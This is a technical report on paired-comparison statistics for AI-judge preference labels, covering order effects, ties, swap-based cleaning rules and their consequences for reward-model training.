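# Statistical models for order effects and ties in AI preference labels

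## Pairwise labels from an AI judge and the rules used to clean them

Developers of language models often need to know which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They can ask people, which is slow and expensive, or use another language model as an AI judge. The recorded outcome of one comparison (first response, second response or tie) is a preference label. Evaluators use large collections of these labels to rank systems. Developers also use them to train reward models, which are networks that give any response a numerical score. They then use those scores to train another model.

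An AI judge's verdict often changes when the two responses swap places in the prompt, and some comparisons end without a winner. Most AI researchers handle both problems with simple cleaning rules, such as calling a pair a draw when the verdict changes with the order. Statisticians who worked on sports results and taste tests met the same problems decades earlier and built models with explicit terms for order and ties.

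### How an AI judge produces a label

Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model read a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picked the response that fitted the principles better. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method today.

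Researchers use AI labels largely because they cost less than human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper. The resulting models also performed similarly. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels.

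Lee and colleagues gave their judge an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and the two candidate responses, and finally a line prompting it to answer "1" or "2". In some versions, the judge first wrote out its thoughts on the two candidates, and this text was added to the prompt before the judge chose. Lee and colleagues took the label from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two digits, rather than from a written answer. They rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. According to Lambert, it is now more common to let the judge explain its reasoning and then state a verdict. A stated verdict holds less information, because "A" looks the same whether the judge favored A slightly or overwhelmingly.

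Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. An order effect is one such bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but it doesn't reduce the order effect if one system's responses always come first.

### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose a judge prefers response i to response j in three comparisons out of four. The odds in favour of i are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds mean that the judge prefers j more often. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back into a probability, so σ(1.10) = 0.75.

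The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a strength and sets the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal to the difference of their strengths:

P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The model can predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. If the odds are 3 to 1 for response i over j, and 2 to 1 for j over k, it multiplies them and predicts odds of 6 to 1 for i over k, a probability of 0.86. On the log scale, the multiplication becomes the sum 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. The predictions depend only on differences between strengths on this scale, so adding ten to every strength leaves them unchanged.

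In this report, the quality gap v is the difference r_i − r_j, which is the log-odds that a judge with no order effect would prefer i to j. An order effect b changes these log-odds to v + b when i comes first and v − b when i comes second. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no term for b.

A reward model replaces the list of strengths with a network, because most responses in a training set turn up in only a handful of comparisons and the score has to carry over to responses that nobody has judged. Given a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the standard loss for one label is

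L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

If the network scores i above j by 1.10, the loss is 0.29 when the label favours i and 1.39 when it favours j. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. If a share q of the labels on a pair favour i, the average loss is smallest when the network's probability for i, σ(r_i − r_j), equals q, which happens when the score difference is log(q/(1 − q)). The learned reward therefore depends on the proportions in the labels, so a cleaning rule that changes those proportions also changes the reward. The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a loss of this shape to the model being trained and uses that model's probabilities in place of the reward.

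The loss also has a slot for a chosen response and a slot for a rejected one, and nowhere to put a tie.

### Four kinds of unclear verdict

Four different events often end up under the same label, or in the same bin.

One kind of tie is the declared tie, in which the judge reports that neither response is better. The usual reason for offering this option is that two solutions may be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them only adds noise (*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, 2026). How often judges declare ties depends on the question. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni compared pairs of generated music clips. It declared a tie on about 7% of pairs when asked about musical quality and on about 23% of the same pairs when asked about fit to the prompt.

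A verdict is inconsistent when the judge names a winner in both display orders but the winner changes with the order. Both choices may be quite definite.

Chance also affects verdicts, because most judges sample their output and can return different verdicts on the same query. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran 50 trials per question with two small OpenAI models and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. This figure reflects order effects as well as chance, because the study also shuffled the display order between trials. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) measured the two effects separately for judges of edited images. Swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, and repeating an identical query reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%.

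When each order gets only one query, random variation in a judge's verdicts can be mistaken for an order effect. A judge with no order effect that picks i with probability 0.75 on every query will give two different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. To establish an order effect, the disagreements must lean towards one position across many pairs. They did in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, where the judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both for 4.2%.

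The last event is a preference cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each verdict is clear on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when the three are combined. *UniSRM* (2026), a reward model for speech, treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgement and discards the samples involved. This is stricter than the Bradley-Terry model requires, because a judge that follows the model still produces some cycles. In the example above, with odds of 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, one round of three comparisons produces the cycle i over j, j over k, k over i with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7, which is 1/14. The opposite cycle has the same probability, so on average one round in seven contains a cycle. The model does rule out one direction being more likely than the other. Hamilton and colleagues show that equal probability for the two directions, in every set of three items, is enough to derive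 the model.

Real AI judges may well violate transitivity. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the pairwise preferences of language models as frequently intransitive, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that leaderboards which compare every system with one fixed baseline rely on transitivity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites work that traced 85–90% of transitivity violations to ties.

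### The rules in use

The rule that needs the fewest judgments is to show each pair once, in random order. *FinTrace* (2026) used this rule to prepare data for DPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared an AI agent's attempt at a financial task with a reference solution, with positions assigned at random. *FinTrace* kept only the pairs where the reference won, which removed declared ties. Random order stops the order effect from favouring either side overall, but each individual label is still subject to it.

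The other rules query the judge twice, once in each order, and differ in what they do next.

Swap-and-draw records a win only if the same response wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. The rule goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), whose *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with GPT-4 as the main judge. They gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, and only GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap more than 60% of the time. Their "conservative" remedy was to query the judge twice and call any inconsistent result a tie, and their "aggressive" one was to assign positions at random and rely on a large number of comparisons. They used the conservative one in their own experiments.

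GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes when Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, and on 85% when they left out all ties. Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes from over 1,300 per turn to about 860.

Their purpose was to score chatbots, where missing a win does little harm. The rule has since become standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it without qualification. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, applied it to five recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The judges compared 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems.

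Under this rule, more than nine in ten of the ties Han and Kim recorded across all five judges came from disagreement between the two orders. Opus 5.5 ended with ties on 11.6% of pairs, but it gave different verdicts in the two orders on 10.6%, so it declared a tie in both orders on at most about 1%. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures are 22.1% and 21.5%. Han and Kim included only pairs where the human voter picked a winner, so at least one person could tell the two responses apart in every tied pair. Chance is not a good explanation for the disagreement in every case. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same combined verdict all three times on every pair that Han and Kim repeated, yet its verdicts differed between orders on about 14% of the full set.

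Swap-and-discard drops a pair when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. Ma and colleagues began with 129,545 comparisons of music clips and kept only those where Qwen3-Omni's verdicts on musical quality and on fit to the prompt both stayed the same when the order was swapped. About 110,000 remained, a loss of 15%. Ties that the judge declared in both orders passed this filter, but Ma and colleagues left them out when they trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that inconsistency is concentrated on close pairs, so the filter removes these disproportionately and the remaining labels are not a random sample of the originals.

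Swap-and-average keeps every pair. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities for the same response across the two orders and used the mean as a soft label. If the judge gives response i a probability of 0.8 when it comes before response j and 0.4 when it comes after, the label is 0.6, and the reward model's loss is 60% of the loss for "i chosen" plus 40% of the loss for "j chosen".

If the judge gives verdicts instead of probabilities, averaging them requires a numerical value for a tie, normally one half. The three two-query rules then treat the possible outcomes as follows.

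| Verdicts in the two orders | Swap-and-draw | Swap-and-discard | Swap-and-average (score for i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and i | win for i | win for i | 1 |
| i and j | tie | dropped | 0.5 |
| i and tie | tie | dropped | 0.75 |
| tie and tie | tie | tie | 0.5 |

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* has a variant that picks the winner at random whenever the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. Over many pairs, this gives each side half the wins, much as a tie would, but it adds noise to each label.

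A plain Bradley-Terry model can't use ties directly, so any rule that leaves them in the data needs a further step. A common one is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Han and Kim did when they ranked their systems. Then swap-and-draw and swap-and-average give the same score in every row of the table except the one where the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other.

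These choices change the reward that a model learns. Suppose that 100 comparisons between i and j yield 60 wins for i, 20 ties and 20 wins for j. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 3 to 1 and a learned reward difference of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 70 to 30 and a difference of 0.85. The method of averaging also matters. Averaging the two probabilities gives the soft label of 0.6 above, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, whereas averaging their log-odds gives 0.49. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting judges, derives this pull towards one half for averaged probabilities whenever there is an order effect. The judge and the responses are the same in each comparison, so the differences come entirely from the rules, each of which makes its own assumptions about the judge.

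## Paired-comparison models with terms for order and ties

The cleaning rules work on labels the judge has already produced. The statistical models below, all extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, instead give a probability for each verdict a judge could return in each display order. An analyst can therefore estimate the order and tie terms together with the strengths.

### The order term

Davidson and Beaver (1977) added an order effect b to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds for i are v + b when it comes first and v − b when it comes second. Adding b to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^b. Suppose v = 1, so that a judge with no order effect would prefer i with odds of 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. If b = ln 4, or about 1.39, coming first multiplies a response's odds by four. With i first, its odds rise to 10.9 to 1, a probability of 0.92. With i second, they fall to 0.68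 to 1, a probability of 0.40, and the judge picks the worse response more often than not.

Measuring the log-odds in both orders is enough to undo this. Their average is v, and half their difference is b. Here the log-odds are 2.39 and −0.39, so v = 1 and b = 1.39. *DIAL* defines a judge's corrected preference in this way and provides a statistical test of whether a judge's b is zero and whether two judges share the same b.

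The same b has a larger effect on the probabilities for close pairs than for lopsided ones. With b = ln 4, swapping two equally good responses lowers the probability for i from 0.80 to 0.20. When v = 4, the swap lowers it only from 0.995 to 0.93. A judge with a constant order effect will therefore give many inconsistent verdicts on close pairs and few on lopsided ones, the pattern *Pair Difficulty Matters* reported. The pattern alone is no evidence that the judge relies more on position when the choice is hard.

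The main assumption is that b is the same for every pair. A judge might favour the first slot more strongly when the responses are long, or on some kinds of task. A single b is then roughly an average, and the corrected gaps will be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

### Two explanations for a tie

Rao and Kupper (1967) began with perception. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a judge who perceives the true gap v plus some random noise, drawn from a logistic distribution, and picks i whenever the total is above zero. Rao and Kupper pointed out that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference. They gave the judge a threshold α. If the perceived difference is above α, the judge picks i. If it is below −α, the judge picks j. Anything in between is a tie. The probabilities are

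P(i wins) = σ(v − α)

P(j wins) = σ(−v − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins)

With α = ln 2, two equally good responses tie one time in three. Glenn and David (1960) had already proposed the same idea with normally distributed noise, the form that taste testers use.

Davidson (1970) instead started from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If a diner orders fish three times as often as meat, adding soup to the menu should make the diner order both less often but leave the ratio at three to one. Davidson treated a tie as an added option, so the ratio of i's wins to j's wins should be e^v whether or not the judge may declare a tie. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

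The axiom does not determine how common ties are, so Davidson added a second requirement: the tie probability is ν times the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Together, the two requirements give each outcome a weight:

i wins: e^(v/2)

j wins: e^(−v/2)

tie: ν

The probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The ratio of the first two weights is e^v, as the choice axiom requires, and the tie's weight is ν times their geometric mean, which is 1. If v = 0, the tie probability is ν/(2 + ν), so equally good responses tie a third of the time when ν = 1 and half the time when ν = 2. Chen and colleagues write the tie weight as twice their parameter, so their value of 1 corresponds to ν = 2.

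The table compares the two models when both predict the same tie rate for equal responses (α = ln 2 and ν = 1).

| Quality gap v | Rao-Kupper: i wins | j wins | tie | Davidson: i wins | j wins | tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.063 | 0.150 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |

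The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models are hard to tell apart on close pairs, but Davidson's model predicts more ties on lopsided ones. When v = 4, it predicts ties on about 12% of comparisons and the Rao-Kupper model on about 3%. An analyst can therefore choose between them by checking how often the judge declares a tie when one response is clearly better.

Dropping the ties does no harm if Davidson's model is right, because the remaining wins and losses follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but it exaggerates the gap if the Rao-Kupper model is right. In the row for v = 1, i wins 0.576 of the time and j wins 0.155, which gives log-odds of 1.31 rather than 1. The comparisons dropped are those in which the perceived difference fell below the threshold. They include a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so the remaining verdicts favour i too strongly.

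Counting a tie as half a win for each side underestimates v under both models. When v = 1, the estimate is 0.90 if the judge follows the Rao-Kupper model and 0.66 if the judge follows Davidson's.

How much the treatment of ties matters depends on how many there are. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs and had no preference in about 11% of their answers. Cattelan fitted the data once with ties counted as half-wins and once with a threshold model with normal noise. The estimated strength of the most popular university, London, relative to the least popular, Stockholm, was 0.982 with half-wins and 0.998 with the threshold model. The other estimates changed less.

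### Whether draws should count towards strength

H. A. David, who wrote the standard survey *The Method of Paired Comparisons* (1988), objected that when only two items are compared, Davidson's model estimates the odds between them as wins divided by losses and ignores the draws. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, illustrates this with two records of 72 games. Player 1 wins 48 and loses 24 in the first, and wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32 in the second. With a draw worth half a point, the score is 48 to 24 in both, but Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 2 for the first record and 4 for the second, which are gaps of 0.69 and 1.39 in log strength.

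Edwards finds this unnatural. If two players draw most of their games, that seems to be evidence that they are close in strength.

One reply appeals to the choice axiom. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) sees an advantage in adding ties without distorting the comparison of wins with losses. Edwards answers that the axiom was meant for choices among several objects. A draw is a result between the same two players, so it is hardly an irrelevant alternative. This seems right, and the axiom alone is a weak defence.

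A better reply uses the model's behavior when many pairs share one value of ν. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that the estimates depend on the data only through the overall number of ties and each item's wins plus half its ties. If other pairs have already established that ν = 1, only the score of 48 to 24 still matters for Edwards's two players, and both records give the same gap, v = 1.04. The draws do count as evidence of closeness. They appeared not to because, with a single pair, ν can take whatever value fits that pair's draws.

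So the objection is strongest when an analyst estimates ν from a single pair or lets it differ from pair to pair, and much weaker for an AI judge that has compared thousands of pairs.

The objection still partly holds, because the size of a gap depends on how prone to ties the judge is in general. For the same score of 48 to 24, the estimated gap is 0.69 if ν = 0, 1.04 if ν = 1 and 1.39 if ν = 2. Edwards notes that when ν = 2, Davidson's model is the same as a Bradley-Terry model in which each game consists of two hidden comparisons, each with half the gap, and a player wins only by winning both.

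In a balanced tournament, where every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. The Rao-Kupper model doesn't always give this order.

Edwards tried to fix Davidson's model by making the strength ratio equal the ratio of expected scores, draws included. The revised model failed the ranking test in balanced three-player tournaments that Edwards constructed, where two players have equal estimated strengths but different scores. Edwards finally proposed estimating the strengths first, counting each draw as half a win, and then estimating how common draws are. Han and Kim used the same first step on AI verdicts.

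For a balanced ranking, counting ties as half-wins gives the same order as Davidson's model but different distances (0.69 against 1.04 in the example above). This difference matters for a reward model, which learns distances. The half-win figure describes the expected score, while Davidson's v describes the odds of a win over a loss when the verdict is decisive, which is closer to the definition of the quality gap.

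With enough verdicts, data from three or more items can help an analyst decide which of these views is closer to the truth. In Davidson's model, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons if one ignores ties, whereas in Edwards's alternative they multiply if one counts ties as half-wins.

### Order and ties in one model

David (1988) combined the two terms. In the version that Glickman gives, the order effect simply joins the quality gap in Davidson's weights. (Glickman's symbol for the order effect is α/2, which corresponds to b.) When i comes first, the weights are

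i wins: e^((v + b)/2)

j wins: e^(−(v + b)/2)

tie: ν

When i comes second, b changes sign. The model reduces to Davidson and Beaver's if ν = 0 and to Davidson's if b = 0.

The first two rows of the table use v = 1, b = ln 4 and ν = 1. With i first, the weights are 3.297, 0.303 and 1, which sum to 4.601. With i second, they are 0.824, 1.213 and 1, which sum to 3.037. Dividing each weight by its sum gives the entries in these rows. The other two rows add the same order effect to the Rao-Kupper model with α = ln 2, so i wins with probability σ(v + b − α) when it is first and σ(v − b − α) when it is second.

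| Model and display order | i wins | j wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| David, i first | 0.717 | 0.066 | 0.217 |
| David, i second | 0.271 | 0.399 | 0.329 |
| Rao-Kupper with b, i first | 0.845 | 0.044 | 0.111 |
| Rao-Kupper with b, i second | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.323 |

Ties are more common when the better response comes second, because its position partly offsets its advantage in quality. At v = b the two effects would cancel completely, and the tie rate in that order would be as high as the model allows. A tie in a single order can therefore occur even when the responses differ in quality.

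When two responses are equally good, the order effect makes a tie less likely in both orders. With these values of b and ν, they tie 29% of the time, compared with 33% without the order effect. An estimate of ν from the tie rate on such pairs therefore has to account for b.

The quality gap is still easy to recover under David's model. With ties dropped, the odds in the two orders are 10.9 to 1 and 0.68 to 1, as before, and the average of their logarithms is the quality gap, 1.

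Published versions of this model do not all use the same tie parameter. In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Yan (2014) multiplies the home team's strength by e^b and leaves the visitor's unchanged. The predictions are identical, but the tie parameter becomes ν times e^(b/2), which would be 2 in the example instead of 1. Tie parameters from two studies can therefore be compared directly only if both studies used the same version.

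A recent model for AI verdicts places the order effect differently. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) asked a language model how two items differ, and recorded which features it mentioned and which item it rated stronger on each. A feature that the judge doesn't mention counts as a tie. Their statistical model has two stages. In the first, the judge either mentions the feature or doesn't, and a larger gap between the items makes a mention more likely. In the second, if the judge has mentioned the feature, it names the first item as stronger with probability σ(v + b), where b is the order effect.

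The formula for silence resembles Davidson's formula for a tie, but it uses the whole gap instead of half, so silence becomes rare more quickly as the gap grows. The more important difference is that b appears only in the second stage of the model of Arnaudo and colleagues, so order can't affect how often the judge is silent. In David's model, order changes the tie rate, from 0.217 to 0.329 in the example. Verdicts in both orders on pairs with a known winner would show which assumption suits a given judge.

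Arnaudo and colleagues also assumed that all features share one order effect. When they fitted a separate effect for each feature, the estimated scores hardly changed, which they attribute to randomizing the display order.

Glickman extends David's model so that both ν and b can vary with the average strength of the two competitors, because strong chess players draw more often than weak ones.

### Graded verdicts

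Some judges give a degree of preference, such as "much better" or "slightly better", so a tie is the middle grade of a longer scale. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, adapted two models to these graded verdicts.

The cumulative model extends the idea of a threshold. The judge perceives the gap plus noise, and cutpoints divide this perceived difference into grades. A seven-grade scale has six cutpoints, placed symmetrically around zero. A three-grade scale has two, at −α and α, which gives the Rao-Kupper model.

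The adjacent-categories model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each pair of neighbouring grades. It becomes Davidson's model when there are three grades, as Cattelan notes. The two ways of explaining a tie therefore lead to two ways of modelling a graded scale.

Agresti tested both models on an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-grade scale. In the adjacent-categories model, the odds that a preference between ribbons 3 and 4 favoured ribbon 3 were 3.4 to 1 for a mild preference, 11.5 to 1 for a moderate one and 38.9 to 1 for a strong one. Before rounding, the second and third figures are the square and cube of the first. A stronger preference is therefore more reliable evidence about which item is better, and reducing the scale to wins and ties discards this information.

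Both models fitted the ribbon data well. Agresti's measure of misfit was 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model and 49.8 for the cumulative one, and a correct model would normally give a value of around 53. It was impossible to tell from 300 comparisons which model described the judge correctly.

Agresti left out order effects in these examples but explained how to include them by shifting all the cutpoints by the same amount when the order changes. For a cumulative model, this is the same as adding b to the gap.

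A second experiment in the same paper shows that standard errors can be misleading when verdicts from the same person are treated as independent. Fifty-three students each compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs. When Agresti treated all the verdicts as independent, the statistic for a difference between the drinks was 7.79 (p-value about 0.02). When Agresti allowed for each student having given three verdicts, it fell to 3.41 (p-value about 0.18). Data from AI judges often contain thousands of verdicts from a single judge, many of them about the same responses, so the assumption of independence is at least as doubtful there.

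### When the data can separate order from quality

Some sets of comparisons contain no information about the order effect b, so a model with a term for order cannot always be fitted. According to *DIAL*, the strengths and the order effect for one judge's verdicts have unique values if and only if the comparisons connect all the items and at least one closed loop of comparisons has a nonzero signed order sum.

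The signed order sum adds one term for each step around the loop from item to item. The term is +1 if the item being left came first in that comparison and −1 if it came second. The quality gaps cancel because the loop ends where it started. This leaves b multiplied by the signed sum, so b can be determined whenever that sum is not zero.

The simplest loop is a pair that the judge has seen in both orders. The walk goes from i to j through the comparison with i first (+1) and returns through the comparison with j first (+1), for a sum of 2. If the judge sees the pair twice in the same order, the steps are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the repetition provides no information about b.

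Swapping isn't essential, however. Suppose that three responses have the true odds below, that coming first multiplies the odds by four, and that the judge sees each pair in only one order:

| First | Second | True odds for the first | Observed odds for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | j | 3 | 12 |
| j | k | 2 | 8 |
| i | k | 6 | 24 |

With no order effect, the observed odds for i over j and for j over k would multiply to the observed odds for i over k, which are 24. They multiply to 96, which is four times as large. This factor of four is e^b, and dividing the odds in each row by it gives the true odds. The signed sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Any loop of three comparisons passes the test, because three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

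Without the comparison between i and k, the remaining odds of 12 and 8 fit an order effect of ln 4 with true odds of 3 and 2 just as well as they fit no order effect with true odds of 12 and 8. Because the comparisons no longer form a loop, no number of further verdicts on these two pairs in the same orders would show which explanation is correct.

A design that contains a loop can still fail to separate the order effect from item quality. If the judge compares A with B, C with B, C with D and A with D, always showing A or C first, the steps around the loop count +1, −1, +1 and −1, so they cancel. An order effect would look exactly like higher quality in A and C. More generally, a design fails whenever the items can be arranged on levels so that the item shown first is always exactly one level above the item shown second.

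If a leaderboard compares every system with one fixed baseline and always puts the baseline second, there are no useful loops, and each system's estimated advantage over the baseline is too large by b. This error is the same for every system, so it cancels out of the gaps between them.

Data for reward models often contain only two responses per prompt. If the judge sees each pair once, the comparisons form thousands of separate pairs with no loops. In that case, b can't be estimated if every response has its own unrestricted strength, even when the display order is random. Showing some of the pairs in both orders solves this if b is the same for all pairs, because those pairs supply an estimate of b that applies to the rest. The other solution is to restrict the strengths. *DIAL* shows that a judge needs fewer comparisons if its scores are combinations of a few patterns shared across judges.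 A reward network also restricts the strengths, since it can't give each response an arbitrary score.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a precise estimate. If the last row of the table had shown k first instead of i, each item would have come first once and second once, and the signed sum would have been 3 instead of 1. If all three log-odds are equally precise, the variance of the estimated b is one-ninth as large in this balanced design.

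The condition also does not guarantee a finite estimate. If one system wins every comparison, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength is infinite, and if a judge always picks the first slot, the best-fitting b is infinite too. Yan faced this problem with the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions lost every game. Yan added a small constant to the number of wins on each side for every pair of teams that had met. For David's model, adding the constant guarantees a single finite solution if the data include at least one tie and if, for every division of the teams into two groups, a team from each group has hosted a team from the other. This requirement is stricter than *DIAL*'s. The table above fails it because i always comes first, while the balanced design meets it.

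The season contained only one tie, and the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models gave almost the same team strengths. Adding a term for home advantage changed some of the strengths considerably.

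## What the swap rules estimate

A swap rule turns two verdicts on the same pair into one label. Swap rules are stated without a probability model, but each gives the right quality gap only if the judge behaves in a particular way. We can use Davidson and Beaver's order term to work out what that behavior is for each rule.

Suppose the judge always names a winner, and picks response i with probability σ(v + b) when i comes first and σ(v − b) when i comes second. With v = 1 and b = ln 4, as before, these probabilities are 0.916 and 0.405. How often the two verdicts agree also depends on how much of the random part of one verdict carries over to the other. The two extreme cases, where none of it carries over and where all of it does, each lead to one of the classical models for ties.

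### If the two verdicts are independent

Independence here means that, for a given pair, the verdict in one order says nothing more about the verdict in the other. The probability that i wins both is then the product σ(v + b)σ(v − b), and the other combinations are products too. Since σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), all four products have the same denominator, and dividing each numerator by e^v leaves a simple weight:

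| Judge's two verdicts | Weight | Probability if v = 1, b = ln 4 |
|---|---|---|
| i both times | e^v | 0.371 |
| j both times | e^(−v) | 0.050 |
| first slot both times | e^b | 0.545 |
| second slot both times | e^(−b) | 0.034 |

Each probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. Swap-and-draw merges the last two rows into a tie with weight e^b + e^(−b), or 2cosh(b). Davidson's model gives a win, a loss and a tie the weights e^(gap/2), e^(−gap/2) and ν. So swap-and-draw labels follow Davidson's model exactly, with a gap of 2v and ν = 2cosh(b). In the example, ν is 4.25 and the rule records a tie on 57.9% of pairs.

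In Davidson's model, ν describes how readily a judge declares ties. The judge in this example never declares one, and its ν depends only on the order effect. Recorded ties therefore depend on the order effect as well as on how close the responses are. A judge with no order effect produces a tie on 39% of pairs with v = 1. A judge with b = ln 4 produces one on 36% of pairs with v = 2, where the quality gap is twice as large. A high tie rate can come from a judge that favours one slot, even when the two systems are not close.

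When b = 0, ν = 2, and equally good responses still tie half the time, just as two coin flips differ half the time.

In the table, the ratio of consistent wins to consistent losses is e^(2v), whatever the order effect, and the ratio of "first slot both times" to "second slot both times" is e^(2b), whatever the quality gap. Swap-and-draw keeps the first ratio but loses the second, because it labels both kinds of inconsistent verdict as ties. An analyst who was sure of independence could still work out the size of b from the number of ties, but not which slot the judge favours.

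The second ratio does not depend on v, so it can be pooled over pairs with very different quality gaps. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the first slot both times on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times on 4.2%. The ratio is 3.6, so b would be about 0.64 if all those judges and pairs shared one order effect.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for ranking systems from several judges' verdicts, estimates b in essentially this way. It groups a judge's verdicts on the same two responses and conditions on how many times the judge picked each response, which removes the quality gap from the formula. For a pair judged once in each order, the calculation uses only the inconsistent verdicts and reduces to the ratio above. A judge that always picks the same slot would get an infinite estimate, so the method adds a small correction to keep it finite.

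The independence assumption is common. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the probabilities for the two orders, but it keeps the two verdicts separate instead of merging them into one label.

### If both verdicts contain the same error

Suppose the judge perceives the gap plus a random error, which is drawn from a logistic distribution and is the same in both orders. With i first, the judge picks i if v + b + error is above zero. With i second, it picks i if v − b + error is above zero.

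If b is positive, i wins both times exactly when it wins from the second slot, which has probability σ(v − b). Likewise, j wins both times with probability σ(−v − b). In all other cases, the judge picks the first slot both times. If b is negative, |b| replaces b in the formulas, and the judge picks the second slot both times in the remaining cases. These are the Rao-Kupper probabilities with α = |b|.

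The order effect works as a threshold here. If the perceived difference is smaller than |b|, position determines the verdict, and swap-and-draw records a tie. With v = 1 and b = ln 4, i wins consistently on 40.5% of pairs, j wins consistently on 8.4%, and the other 51.1% are ties.

The tie rates under the two assumptions are similar when the order effect is strong and completely different when there is none:

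| Quality gap v | Independent, b = 0 | Independent, b = ln 4 | Same error, b = 0 | Same error, b = ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.579 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.064 |

### Where real judges fall

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends partly on the judge. If a judge samples its output, the error from sampling is independent across queries. Other judges hardly vary across repeated queries, as Han and Kim found for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

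Whether the two verdicts are independent also depends on what v refers to. For someone building a leaderboard, v is the overall gap between two systems across many prompts, and system i will do unusually well on some prompts and badly on others. A response's quality doesn't change when it moves to the other slot, so this variation affects both verdicts, which can then be far from independent. For someone training a reward model, v is the gap between two particular responses and already includes this variation. Only the judge's randomness remains, so the same verdicts can be close to independent.

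Most data will lie between the two extremes. In the example, positive dependence between the verdicts raises the probabilities of a consistent win and a consistent loss by c each, and lowers the probability of a tie by 2c. The value of c ranges from 0 for independent verdicts to 0.034 for a fully shared error.

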